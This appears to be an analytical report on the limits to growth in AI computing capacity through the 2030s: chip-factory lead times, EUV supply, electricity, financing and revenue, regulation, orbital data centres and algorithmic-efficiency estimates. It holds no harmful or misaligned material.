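In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that growth in computing will slow because larger projects take longer. Investors are reluctant to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, because a mistake would be ruinous. They are more likely to fund an expansion of about tenfold, see what the new systems earn, and then decide on the next step. How fast a developer can grow is therefore limited by the lead time, which is the time between a decision and its results.

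| What the developer has to do | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

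Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold expansion adds about a year to the lead time, and the delays accumulate. OpenAI had at least $15 billion worth of computing equipment and was expanding it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the equipment would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

The essay also covers the main objections. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. A government could speed up construction by paying for everything in advance, and robots might eventually do some of the building. Investors might learn to predict the returns without waiting for them. Epoch AI accepts that the extra delay could be as short as four months per tenfold expansion, but still expects a slowdown.

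Some projects have since moved faster than the essay assumed. It projected that Meta's Hyperion site would reach 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI's newer estimate is that the site will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would take well over 1.5 gigawatts. In October 2026 TSMC announced an extra 3-nanometre factory in Tainan that should start production in the first half of 2028, less than two years later, though TSMC may have prepared the site in advance.

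Lead times would also slow growth less at 25 per cent a year than at the rates Epoch AI was considering. A stock that grows 2.2-fold a year grows tenfold in about three years. If that took a year longer, annual growth would fall from 120 to about 80 per cent. At 25 per cent a year, tenfold growth takes just over ten years. By this reference's calculations, one extra year would reduce the rate to about 23 per cent, and a delay in proportion to the one Epoch AI projects for OpenAI would reduce it to about 19 per cent. Steady growth is also easier to plan for, because a supplier that expects 25 per cent more orders every year can start building a factory five years before it needs the output.

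Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, is more optimistic about the near term and finds no single compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030. Chip supply and electricity could each become a bottleneck, but the report projects that computing capacity will keep growing 2.3-fold a year and AI's energy demand 1.6-fold. Developers can spread their work over several data centres, so they do not need enormous amounts of power in one place. They also have a strong incentive to keep building, because AI that automated a large part of the economy's work would be worth trillions of dollars.

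If AI capacity grows 1.6-fold a year from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, it will reach about 315 gigawatts in 2030. But *AI in 2030* also expects AI data centres to use 1.2 per cent of the world's electricity that year, or about 400 TWh, which would run only about 90 gigawatts of capacity at half power. The two figures differ so much because AI capacity in 2025 was larger than the projection assumed.

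Spreading work over many sites will still be possible after 2030, and the incentive to build will remain if AI keeps improving. An industry that uses 1 or 2 per cent of the world's electricity and a fifth of its EUV machines can grow for several years by outbidding other customers, but this argument will be much weaker after 2030. At 380 gigawatts, AI would use over 4 per cent of the world's electricity and would need most of the EUV machines to keep growing. The case for growth to 2030 also extrapolates recent trends over about five years, which provides little support for the ten years after that.

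### Computing in orbit

Data centres in orbit would need no grid connection, and in the right orbit they would have almost constant sunlight. At SpaceX's planned ratio of 100 kilowatts per ton, a gigawatt of capacity would weigh 10,000 tons. If a tenth of the net increase in 2031 went into orbit, rockets would have to lift 95,000 tons that year, compared with the about 2,500 tons a year that SpaceX lifts now.

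Cooling is harder in a vacuum because no air or water can carry the heat away, so the satellite has to radiate it. A flat panel at 60°C, radiating from both sides, sheds about 1.2 kilowatts per square metre, so radiating a gigawatt takes about 0.8 square kilometres of panel. The solar panels would be larger, at about 3 square kilometres. These areas assume solar cells that are 25 per cent efficient and radiators that absorb no heat from the Sun or the Earth. Cooling is therefore possible, but the radiators and their pumps add weight.

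SpaceX's ratio allows only 10 kilograms per kilowatt for the whole satellite, including panels, radiators and computers. Nvidia's GB200 server rack weighs about 1.4 tons and draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so it would use up the entire allowance by itself. A satellite would not need the rack's heavy steel frame, but its designers would have to remove most of the rack's weight to leave enough for the rest of the satellite.

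For *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), Google researchers exposed one of the company's AI chips to a proton beam. The memory was the most sensitive part, and it began to show irregularities at nearly three times the dose they expect a shielded satellite to receive in five years. They also estimated that launch prices could fall to $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s, and that launching a data centre would then cost about as much as powering one on Earth.

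SpaceX's ratio gives a similar result. At $200 a kilogram, launching a gigawatt would cost $2 billion. On Earth, a gigawatt running at full power for five years would use about $2.6 billion of electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour. At $1,500 a kilogram, about the list price for a full Falcon Heavy rocket, the launch would cost $15 billion.

Repairing chips in orbit is another problem. Musk told Dwarkesh Patel that most faulty chips fail early, so SpaceX could find them in tests on the ground. Even if he is right, the chips will become obsolete, and because the solar panels and radiators in orbit normally retire with them, SpaceX would have to launch complete replacements.

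Patel also objected that energy makes up only 10 to 15 per cent of a data centre's cost, which limits what free sunlight can save. Musk answered that the problem is getting enough electricity at any price, since chip production is growing much faster than power generation outside China. His answer is convincing only if chips are more plentiful than power. Making chips for satellites requires the same EUV machines as making them for data centres on the ground, and this would also be true if SpaceX made them at Terafab. Orbital data centres may help if electricity becomes the tighter limit later in the 2030s, but they would not relieve a chip shortage.

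### The first limit at 25 per cent a year

If AI capacity grows from 380 gigawatts in 2030, the supply of EUV machines would probably be the first worldwide limit. If ASML's sales level off at 110 machines a year, those in use at the start of 2033 could supply about 290 gigawatts of AI capacity that year, even if they were used for nothing else. Growth of 25 per cent a year would require 297 gigawatts. The date depends on Dylan Patel's ratio of gigawatts to machines. If each machine could support twice as many gigawatts, AI would not reach the limit until 2038.

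ASML could postpone the limit by continuing to expand. If its sales grew by 20 per cent a year after 2028, about 4,800 machines would be in use at the start of 2040. They could make enough chips for nearly 1,400 gigawatts a year, just short of the 1,420 required, but again only if all of them made AI chips. ASML would have to sell more than 800 machines in 2039, about twelve times its present rate. From 2018 to 2025 its EUV sales grew by about 15 per cent a year. Faster machines would reduce the number needed, and ASML already sells upgrades that let existing ones process more wafers.

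The machines would cost too little to be the obstacle. ASML sold its EUV machines for an average of $270 million each in the third quarter of 2026, so the 3.5 needed to supply a gigawatt of AI capacity a year cost less than $1 billion. Each gigawatt costs $12.5 billion to $40 billion, and the same machines can supply another one every year. Chipmakers could afford to pay ASML and its suppliers far more to expand, but those companies would have to start years before the machines were needed.

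If chip production kept up, electricity would become the tighter limit, probably in the mid-2030s, when AI's electricity demand would be growing by more each year than the whole world's does now. The grid is already limiting construction in places such as Northern Virginia.

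## Who would pay for it, and whether governments would allow it

Even if factories and power companies could keep up with growth from 380 gigawatts to four terawatts, somebody would have to pay for the equipment. The table shows what the gross additions required for 26.5 per cent growth would cost at the Wachters' figure of $12.5 billion per gigawatt and at their upper figure of $40 billion.

| | 2031 | 2040 | All ten years |
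|---|---|---|---|
| Gross additions | 196 GW | 1,629 GW | 7,000 GW |
| Cost at $12.5 billion per GW | $2.4 trillion | $20 trillion | $88 trillion |
| Share of world output | 2% | 13% | 6% |
| Cost at $40 billion per GW | $7.8 trillion | $65 trillion | $281 trillion |
| Share of world output | 6% | 40% | 20% |

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, work with world output of about $104 trillion in 2025, and the table lets it grow by 3 per cent a year. (Some estimates for 2025 are about a tenth higher, which would lower the shares slightly.)

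At the lower price, spending on AI equipment in 2040 would be a larger share of world output than health care is now. At the higher price, $40 billion per gigawatt, it would be 40 per cent of world output. The world currently invests about a quarter of its output in everything, including houses, roads and power stations, so the path is unaffordable at that price unless the world economy grows much faster than usual.

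### What a gigawatt costs

The evidence favours the higher price. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the cost of a 200-megawatt site for training AI at $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. The building accounts for $2.2 billion, the power connection for $0.4 billion and computing equipment for $5.6 billion. Epoch AI estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes on computing hardware. The broker Bernstein estimated $35 billion in late 2025, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), while Nvidia spoke of $50 billion to $60 billion.

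Costs seem to be rising with each generation of chips. Foxconn, which assembles servers for Nvidia, expects a gigawatt of the new Vera Rubin systems to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

The Wachters' $12.5 billion is the midpoint of a range they attribute to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It is close to the annual cost of owning and running a gigawatt, which Epoch AI calculates at about $8.5 billion, or $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years. The Wachters may therefore have used something like a year's rent as the purchase price.

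### Why AI's share of spending cannot keep rising

The number of gigawatts that the industry can add in a year follows from how much the world spends on them:

gigawatts added = world output × AI equipment's share of output ÷ cost per gigawatt

In growth rates, this becomes

growth in gigawatts added ≈ growth of the economy + growth in AI's share − growth in cost per gigawatt

If additions grow at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. With the economy growing by 3 per cent and costs constant, 26.5 per cent growth requires AI's share of output to rise by about 23 per cent a year. (That means a share of 2 per cent becoming about 2.5 per cent, not 25.)

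Spending a rising share of world output on AI can drive growth for several years, and it has driven most of the recent growth. The five largest builders' forecast spending for 2026 is only about 0.7 per cent of world output. But a share that grows by 23 per cent a year doubles every three and a half years. At $12.5 billion per gigawatt it would pass 100 per cent around 2050, and at $40 billion around 2044. The share would have to stop rising long before then, because people also need food, housing and other things.

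Suppose spending were limited to 5 per cent of output. That is about twice the share of American output that went into railways between 1865 and 1890, which Van Nieuwerburgh puts at 2.4 per cent. At a cost of $12.5 billion per gigawatt, capacity could grow by 26.5 per cent a year until 2035. Growth would then slow to less than 7 per cent by 2040, when the stock would be about 2.2 terawatts. At $40 billion per gigawatt, spending would reach the limit in the first year, and capacity would grow by an average of only 7 per cent a year, to about 740 gigawatts.

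If cheaper equipment reduced the cost of a gigawatt by 10 per cent a year from $12.5 billion, AI's share would need to rise only from 2 to 5 per cent over the decade. So far there is no sign of such a fall.

### Nesov's case for a slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, applied similar arithmetic to the largest training systems, the sets of chips on which developers train their leading models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100 chips. Nesov expected the company's site at Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2026. The Abilene system would perform about 160 times as many operations per second as the GPT-4 system, which is growth of 3.55-fold a year.

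Better chips make training systems only 1.4 times as powerful each year, and the rest of the growth comes from spending more. A leading training system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and was due to cost $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. On the same trend, one would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would fund unless AI had become far more capable by then. Training systems would have become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, but once spending stops rising, only the gain from better chips remains, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

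The slowdown would be more severe in gigawatts. A constant budget buys roughly the same number of gigawatts every year, so the stock would level off.

Some readers of the essay replied that Nvidia's large profit margins would shrink, making data centres 30 to 60 per cent cheaper. Nesov answered that even a 60 per cent saving would bring the 2050 date forward by less than three years. It would matter more for a ten-year target, because the same budget would buy 2.5 times as many gigawatts, a one-time gain equal to almost four years of growth at 26.5 per cent.

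Another reader expected chip production to keep growing by about 30 per cent a year after the slowdown. That alone would be enough for the 25 per cent path if power use per square millimetre of chip stayed constant. However, the reader admitted that 30 per cent might be too optimistic after 2035. Even if production did grow that fast, it would still be unclear who would buy the chips.

A system costing $770 billion looks less outlandish now than when Nesov wrote, because the five largest builders expect to spend about that much in 2026 alone, though across many sites and purposes. Nesov's forecast was also conditional, as he thought funding could not support the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

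### Whether AI revenue could pay for it

AI developers could avoid Nesov's limit if their sales grew fast enough to pay for the expansion. Anthropic and OpenAI have the most informative financial accounts, because AI is their whole business.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
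| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Latest annualised revenue | $81 billion (October) | about $50 billion (November) |
| Spending commitments | $901 billion, of which $452 billion by the end of 2030 | $750 billion through 2030 |

Anthropic's figures come from its share-offering documents, as summarised in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from press reports. The quarterly results are from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), the annualised revenue is from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), and the commitments are from Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). According to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn,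 says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026), the Financial Times gives a higher operating loss of $13.5 billion.

Anthropic's results are the best evidence for the reply to Nesov. The company nearly covered its operating costs, including the computing it rents, while its revenue rose by 47 per cent in one quarter. That was down from 144 per cent in the previous quarter, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari*, but growth of 47 per cent a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

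OpenAI's results are much weaker. Its annualised revenue did not grow in October or November, and its quarterly performance was almost 20 per cent below its projections. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts the company's cash losses at $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The 2027 figure comes from a plan in which revenue triples to $105 billion that year, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

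Epoch AI puts the cost at $8.5 billion per gigawatt a year, so 380 gigawatts would have to bring in about $3.2 trillion a year to pay for itself. Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $131 billion a year. If all other AI sales bring in the same amount, total AI revenue would have to grow about 12-fold by the end of 2030, or by almost 90 per cent a year. The two companies are growing faster than that, but they would have to keep growing that fast for four years from a much larger base.

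Four terawatts of AI capacity would have to bring in about $34 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho estimate that all the world's workers together earn about $50 trillion a year today. AI could hardly earn $34 trillion by selling better software, because the whole software industry is far smaller. It would have to do a large part of the world's paid work, or create new work of similar value.

The two companies' commitments provide another check. After the first year, Anthropic has promised to spend about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. OpenAI's commitments come to almost $190 billion a year if they fall evenly between 2027 and 2030. At $8.5 billion per gigawatt, the two sums together would pay for about 36 gigawatts. If the two companies kept the 15 to 20 per cent of working AI capacity that they had at the end of 2025, the world total would be 180 to 240 gigawatts, well short of 380,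 though they can still sign more contracts before 2030.

Potlogea and Ho argue that much higher spending could be justified. They use GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, to estimate how much investment would be best for society. Their estimate for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24 per cent of world output, because automating work sooner is worth so much. The estimate falls to about 15 per cent if investors are unsure how much work AI can automate and developers capture only part of the benefit. By that standard, spending 13 per cent of output in 2040 could be sensible.

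But the default version of GATE also predicts economic growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They cannot fully explain why actual investment is so far below the model's figure. GATE is a reason not to dismiss a high share as irrational, but it is weak evidence that investors will provide the money.

### Borrowed money

The companies building data centres used to pay for them mostly out of their own profits, but outside investors now provide much of the money. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the large companies' computing needs will cost $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028, with more than half of the money coming from outside investors. About 40 per cent of the total would be debt. Most of that debt, about $800 billion, would come from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies.

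Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is the best-known example. Meta sold 80 per cent of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. A joint venture called Beignet then borrowed $27 billion towards the $30 billion cost, which is about what Epoch AI would expect a two-gigawatt site to cost without its computing equipment. Meta will rent the site on four-year leases from 2029 and can leave at the end of any of them. If it leaves and the site sells for less than a guaranteed price, Meta has to make up the difference.

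Beignet pays 6.58 per cent interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly. In return, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet. The large builders have about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion is off their balance sheets. Debt therefore funds more of the expansion than their balance sheets show.

Higher interest rates alone would not stop construction. For a server that lasts five years, a rise in the interest rate from 6 to 9 per cent increases the yearly cost by only about 8 per cent, because most of that cost is depreciation. For a building with a 20-year loan, the increase is about 26 per cent. A refusal to lend would disrupt construction far more, because lenders typically provide 70 to 80 per cent of the money for data-centre buildings and power connections, and few developers could replace it with their own.

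A fall in share prices would hit AI developers first, since they depend on selling shares to cover their losses. According to Radar Digital, OpenAI has cut its fundraising target to $20 billion, less than half of what it expects to lose in 2026. Suppliers have also been funding their customers' growth. AMD, Broadcom, Google and other investors planned to put $26 billion into Anthropic around its share offering, and Anthropic could issue up to $42 billion in notes to Broadcom. If chip companies' share prices fell, they would have less money to invest in their customers.

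Developers also have to order computing long before they know what they will earn. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Amodei was buying less computing than he could because even a slight misjudgment could ruin Anthropic. In early December, The Information reported signs of weaker demand, including unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates.

A crash would also do more lasting harm to AI capacity than the telecommunications crash did to fibre-optic cable, because the cable was still useful years later, while AI equipment needs constant replacement. On the 26.5 per cent path, halving gross additions for a year would stop growth. Two such years would raise the growth needed in the decade's other eight years to 34 per cent a year.

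### Waits, bans and local opposition

Governments could slow AI even if the money were available, but many current proposals would restrict the training of new models and leave companies free to build data centres. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined possible laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies.

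Amodei also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers may use a powerful new model to help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

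These waits would not directly reduce the number of gigawatts, because the chips could keep serving customers or running other experiments. But they could slow growth indirectly by delaying better models, which bring in the revenue that pays for new chips. If a new generation of models normally took a year, a 90-day wait stretched that to fifteen months, and spending slowed in proportion, capacity growth would drop from 26.5 to about 21 per cent a year. That is close to a worst case, since developers could do much of their other work during the wait.

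Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law to permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. It had not passed by early December 2026. The ban would still allow companies to run data centres for permitted models, but it would remove one of the main reasons to build several terawatts of capacity. Investors who expect AI to take over much of the world's work would have to lower their forecasts, so the ban could greatly reduce installed capacity even if the law did not mention data centres.

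Local opposition affects capacity directly, because a data centre needs planning permission and a grid connection. Residents worry about electricity prices in particular. According to HEC Paris, a House of Representatives committee voted 52–0 to advance a bill that would make state regulators consider ways for data centres to pay their own costs. The business school also describes a study of 420 planned American data centres, in which Olivier Darmouni, Clemens Lehner and Yuqi Zhang find that the effect on electricity prices may be modest nationally but much larger in a few regions.

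Making data centres pay more for electricity would probably not deter many builders. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about prices and usage, a gigawatt site spends about $0.6 billion a year on electricity, or 7 per cent of its yearly cost. Doubling the electricity price would therefore raise that cost by only 7 per cent. Refusals and long delays are a greater threat, because a site without permission or power earns nothing.

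If a government stopped all new sites, companies could still replace the chips in existing ones. Capacity in gigawatts would stop growing in that country, but computing capacity could still grow as chips became more efficient. A limit on training would slow the arrival of better models, while capacity in gigawatts would keep rising.

Companies could also build elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, says that China is mobilising to catch up with the United States and that the Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers. Most other countries would have to start from very little. Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single site in New Carlisle, Indiana. A strict American limit would therefore slow the growth of world capacity for some years, even if other governments welcomed developers.

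## Better algorithms and more data as substitutes for more hardware

Better algorithms let developers do more with each gigawatt of capacity. They have improved so quickly that AI could keep advancing even if a lack of chips, power or money held capacity growth far below 25 per cent a year. They do not add capacity, so they cannot help it reach four terawatts. How much hardware they can replace depends on how fast they improve, and on whether they would keep improving that fast if hardware growth slowed.

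### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers collect models from different years, estimate the computing power used to train each one, and fit a line relating performance to computing power. If this year's models match the performance of last year's with a sixth of the computing power, efficiency has grown sixfold.

The hard part is measuring performance over many years, because tests of AI quickly go out of date. A test that can separate today's best models would have given every model of 2019 a score near zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 38 tests into a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. When the same models take two tests, their scores reveal how much harder one test is than the other. Each model ends up with one capability score, C, which depends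 on the computing power that went into its training, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more computing power, and b captures the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained by the same method. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168. Among the best models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, and the yearly saving in computing power is therefore

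e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result is very sensitive to k, which is in the exponent. The Llama 2 family alone implies a fourfold gain each year, and Llama 3.1 implies a 20-fold gain. Including statistical error widens the range to between no gain and a 50-fold gain. Under the central estimate, the best models would have gained about 0.3 points a year with no increase in training compute, compared with the 0.55 they actually gained.

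### Estimates from 2.5-fold to 60-fold a year

The usual estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) averages four earlier results to give a newer, slightly lower estimate of about 2.5-fold a year. Half the weight in that average goes to the cost of running models rather than training them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year. Better algorithms accounted for about threefold of that, and competition and cheaper hardware accounted for the rest.

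Other estimates are much higher. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 and 2025 papers, gave a best guess of tenfold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Unlike most estimates, his is meant to cover post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers publish little about the computing power this stage uses, so the guess has little data behind it. A forecaster settles on 6.3-fold a year in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*.

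The highest figure, about 60-fold a year, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It describes how fast the training budget needed to match an existing level of ability falls. Catching up can be much faster than advancing the frontier, because followers can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's answers.

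| Source | What improves | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training, for a fixed capability score | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running models, hardware excluded | 3-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Tadepalli | Average of four estimates | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's guess) | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
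| MIRI | Catching up with an existing level | 60-fold | – |

Several estimates of algorithmic progress cluster around three- or fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that some of them concern training and others running costs, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Threefold a year is a reasonable working figure for the past decade, but the true rate could easily be half or twice that.

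### Gains that appear only at large scale

Most of these estimates assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of computing power in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with and without the main inventions of 2012 to 2023. At small scale they could account for a total gain of less than 100-fold, while the 2024 analysis implies about 22,000-fold over the same period.

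Most of the gap comes from a single invention, the Transformer, which can process a whole passage at once. It replaced the LSTM, the standard language model until 2017, which reads text one word at a time. The Transformer uses less computing power than the LSTM, and the difference grows with the size of the training run. In one comparison, a modern Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power at a low level of performance and a twenty-ninth at a higher level. At the scale of 2017's training runs, the LSTM would have needed about 77 times as much computing power as the Transformer.

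Extending these trends to the amount of computing power typical of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a gain of 352-fold to the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers. A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from adds another 3.7-fold, again mainly at large scale. The remaining inventions add only 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, they come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. (The extrapolation is a long one, since training runs of that size are more than 10,000 times larger than the biggest experiments, and more than 100,000 times larger than those with LSTMs.)

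An invention from 2017 can therefore produce measured progress for years afterwards, simply because developers train larger models. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a recent type of Transformer that activates only part of its network for each word. Its advantage over LSTMs grows by 63 per cent a year as training runs get larger, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. Developers in the 2030s will start from the methods of 2030, so a rate of progress measured against the methods of 2012 may greatly overstate what they can still gain.

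### Effective compute when gigawatts grow slowly

Suppose that AI capacity grows by only 6.8 per cent a year, the Wachters' long-run rate. If operations per watt rise by 40 per cent a year, close to the historical trend for leading chips, and algorithmic efficiency triples, effective compute grows by a factor of

1.068 × 1.40 × 3 ≈ 4.5

With 25 per cent growth in gigawatts, the factor is 1.25 × 1.40 × 3, or about 5.3. The next table repeats the calculation for slower gains in efficiency. Its middle row combines the 25 per cent yearly improvement, which is within Nvidia's range, with the 2.1-fold gain from Gundlach and colleagues. The last row shows the result if both trends slow to far below their recent rates.

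| Yearly gains in efficiency | No growth in gigawatts | 6.8% growth | 25% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips 40%, algorithms 3-fold | 4.2-fold | 4.5-fold | 5.3-fold |
| Chips 25%, algorithms 2.1-fold | 2.6-fold | 2.8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Chips 10%, algorithms 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.8-fold |

After ten years, the faster path has 4.8 times as many gigawatts as the slower one, and so 4.8 times as much effective compute in every row. The slower path reaches the faster path's year-ten level of effective compute about a year later with the efficiency gains in the top row, and almost four years later with those in the bottom row. Capacity growth therefore matters most when algorithms and chips are improving slowly.

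Faster growth in gigawatts has an even smaller effect on the abilities of the best models, because capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models would improve by 0.37 points a year if gigawatts grew by 6.8 per cent a year, and by 0.40 points if they grew by 25 per cent. Both figures are based on Ho and colleagues' sixfold yearly gain in algorithms and on training runs that grow in line with the world's computing capacity, and both are well below the recent rate of 0.55 points a year.

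Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that effective compute now grows about tenfold a year. They multiply a 1.5-fold gain in operations per dollar, 2.5-fold growth in spending and a threefold gain from better algorithms to get 11.25, then round down. The first two factors, which cover hardware, multiply to 3.75, close to the yearly growth of the largest training runs. The world's total stock of AI chips has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Using that figure for hardware would lower the estimate for effective compute to 7.5-fold a year.

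The Google DeepMind researchers also calculate that if spending stopped growing, better chips and algorithms alone would still reduce the cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year. A task that takes $1 billion of computing today would then cost under $1,000 in ten years. They acknowledge that much useful work may move to newer models that need far more computing power, which would reduce the saving. Making existing tasks cheaper is also a weaker result than gaining new abilities.

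### Where the 25-fold figure comes from

To estimate that AI research effort is growing 25-fold a year, MacAskill and Moorhouse begin, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, with the leading training runs, whose computing power grows 4.5-fold a year. With a threefold gain in algorithms, effective training compute grows 13.5-fold, which they round down to ten. They then assume that developers could put all of this progress into running models of the same ability more cheaply, so that the same chips could run ten times as many AI researchers. Since the computing power available for inference grows about 2.5-fold a year, the number of AI researchers can grow by

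10 × 2.5 = 25-fold

The 2.5 figure is approximate. The total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grew 2.3-fold a year from 2019, and MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that inference uses a roughly constant share of it. AI companies' revenue growth, adjusted for cheaper chips, suggests about 2.7-fold a year.

The claim that better training makes models cheaper to run is harder to defend. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite prices as evidence. Using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in late 2022, cost $20 per million tokens (words or parts of words) at its launch and about $0.04 within three years, a fall of roughly tenfold a year. But some of that fall came from better chips, which the growth in inference computing already includes.

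A footnote also gives a less favourable trade-off. If developers keep a model's size and its training text in balance, halving the running cost takes four times as much effective training compute. Tenfold growth in effective training compute would then allow only about 3.2 times as many copies, and research effort would grow about eightfold a year. Using the threefold gain in running efficiency from *The Price of Progress* instead gives 7.5-fold growth.

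MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless regard 25-fold growth a year as a minimum. Their calculation leaves out post-training, which Anthropic has informally estimated adds another threefold gain a year. Including it would raise the total to 75-fold. Developers could also use the extra computing power to run smarter models instead of more copies, which often helps research more.

The two authors do not expect current rates to continue. The table gives their scenarios for the decade from 2025 and for the ten years after AI matches the total research effort of humans. The last column shows how fast capacity in gigawatts would have to grow to supply the inference computing if operations per watt rose by 40 per cent a year and inference kept a constant share of capacity.

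| Scenario | Training compute | Algorithms | Inference compute | AI research effort | Implied growth in gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next decade, moderate | 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 2.5-fold | 12-fold | 79% |
| Next decade, rapid | 2.5-fold | 8-fold | 2.5-fold | 50-fold | 79% |
| After matching humans, conservative | No growth | 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 5-fold | 43% |
| After matching humans, aggressive | 2-fold | 5-fold | 2.5-fold | 25-fold | 79% |

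Even the conservative scenario requires capacity to grow far faster than 25 per cent a year. In the moderate scenario, capacity would grow about 330-fold in a decade, from 30 gigawatts worldwide to almost ten terawatts by 2035. If capacity grew by 25 per cent a year and everything else matched the conservative scenario, AI research effort would grow about 4.4-fold a year. If capacity grew by 6.8 per cent a year, research effort would grow about 3.7-fold a year. The hardware assumption is therefore implausible, but research effort would grow rapidly even without it.

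MacAskill and Moorhouse contrast these rates with human research effort, which grows by at most 4 per cent a year. AI effort would still grow much faster if the comparison also counted improvements in human researchers' tools, which now let a biologist sequence in a day a genome that once took years. If better tools added 10 per cent a year to each researcher's output, human effort would grow by about 14 per cent a year. AI effort growing 25-fold a year would then be growing about 170 times as fast as human effort, instead of 600 times.

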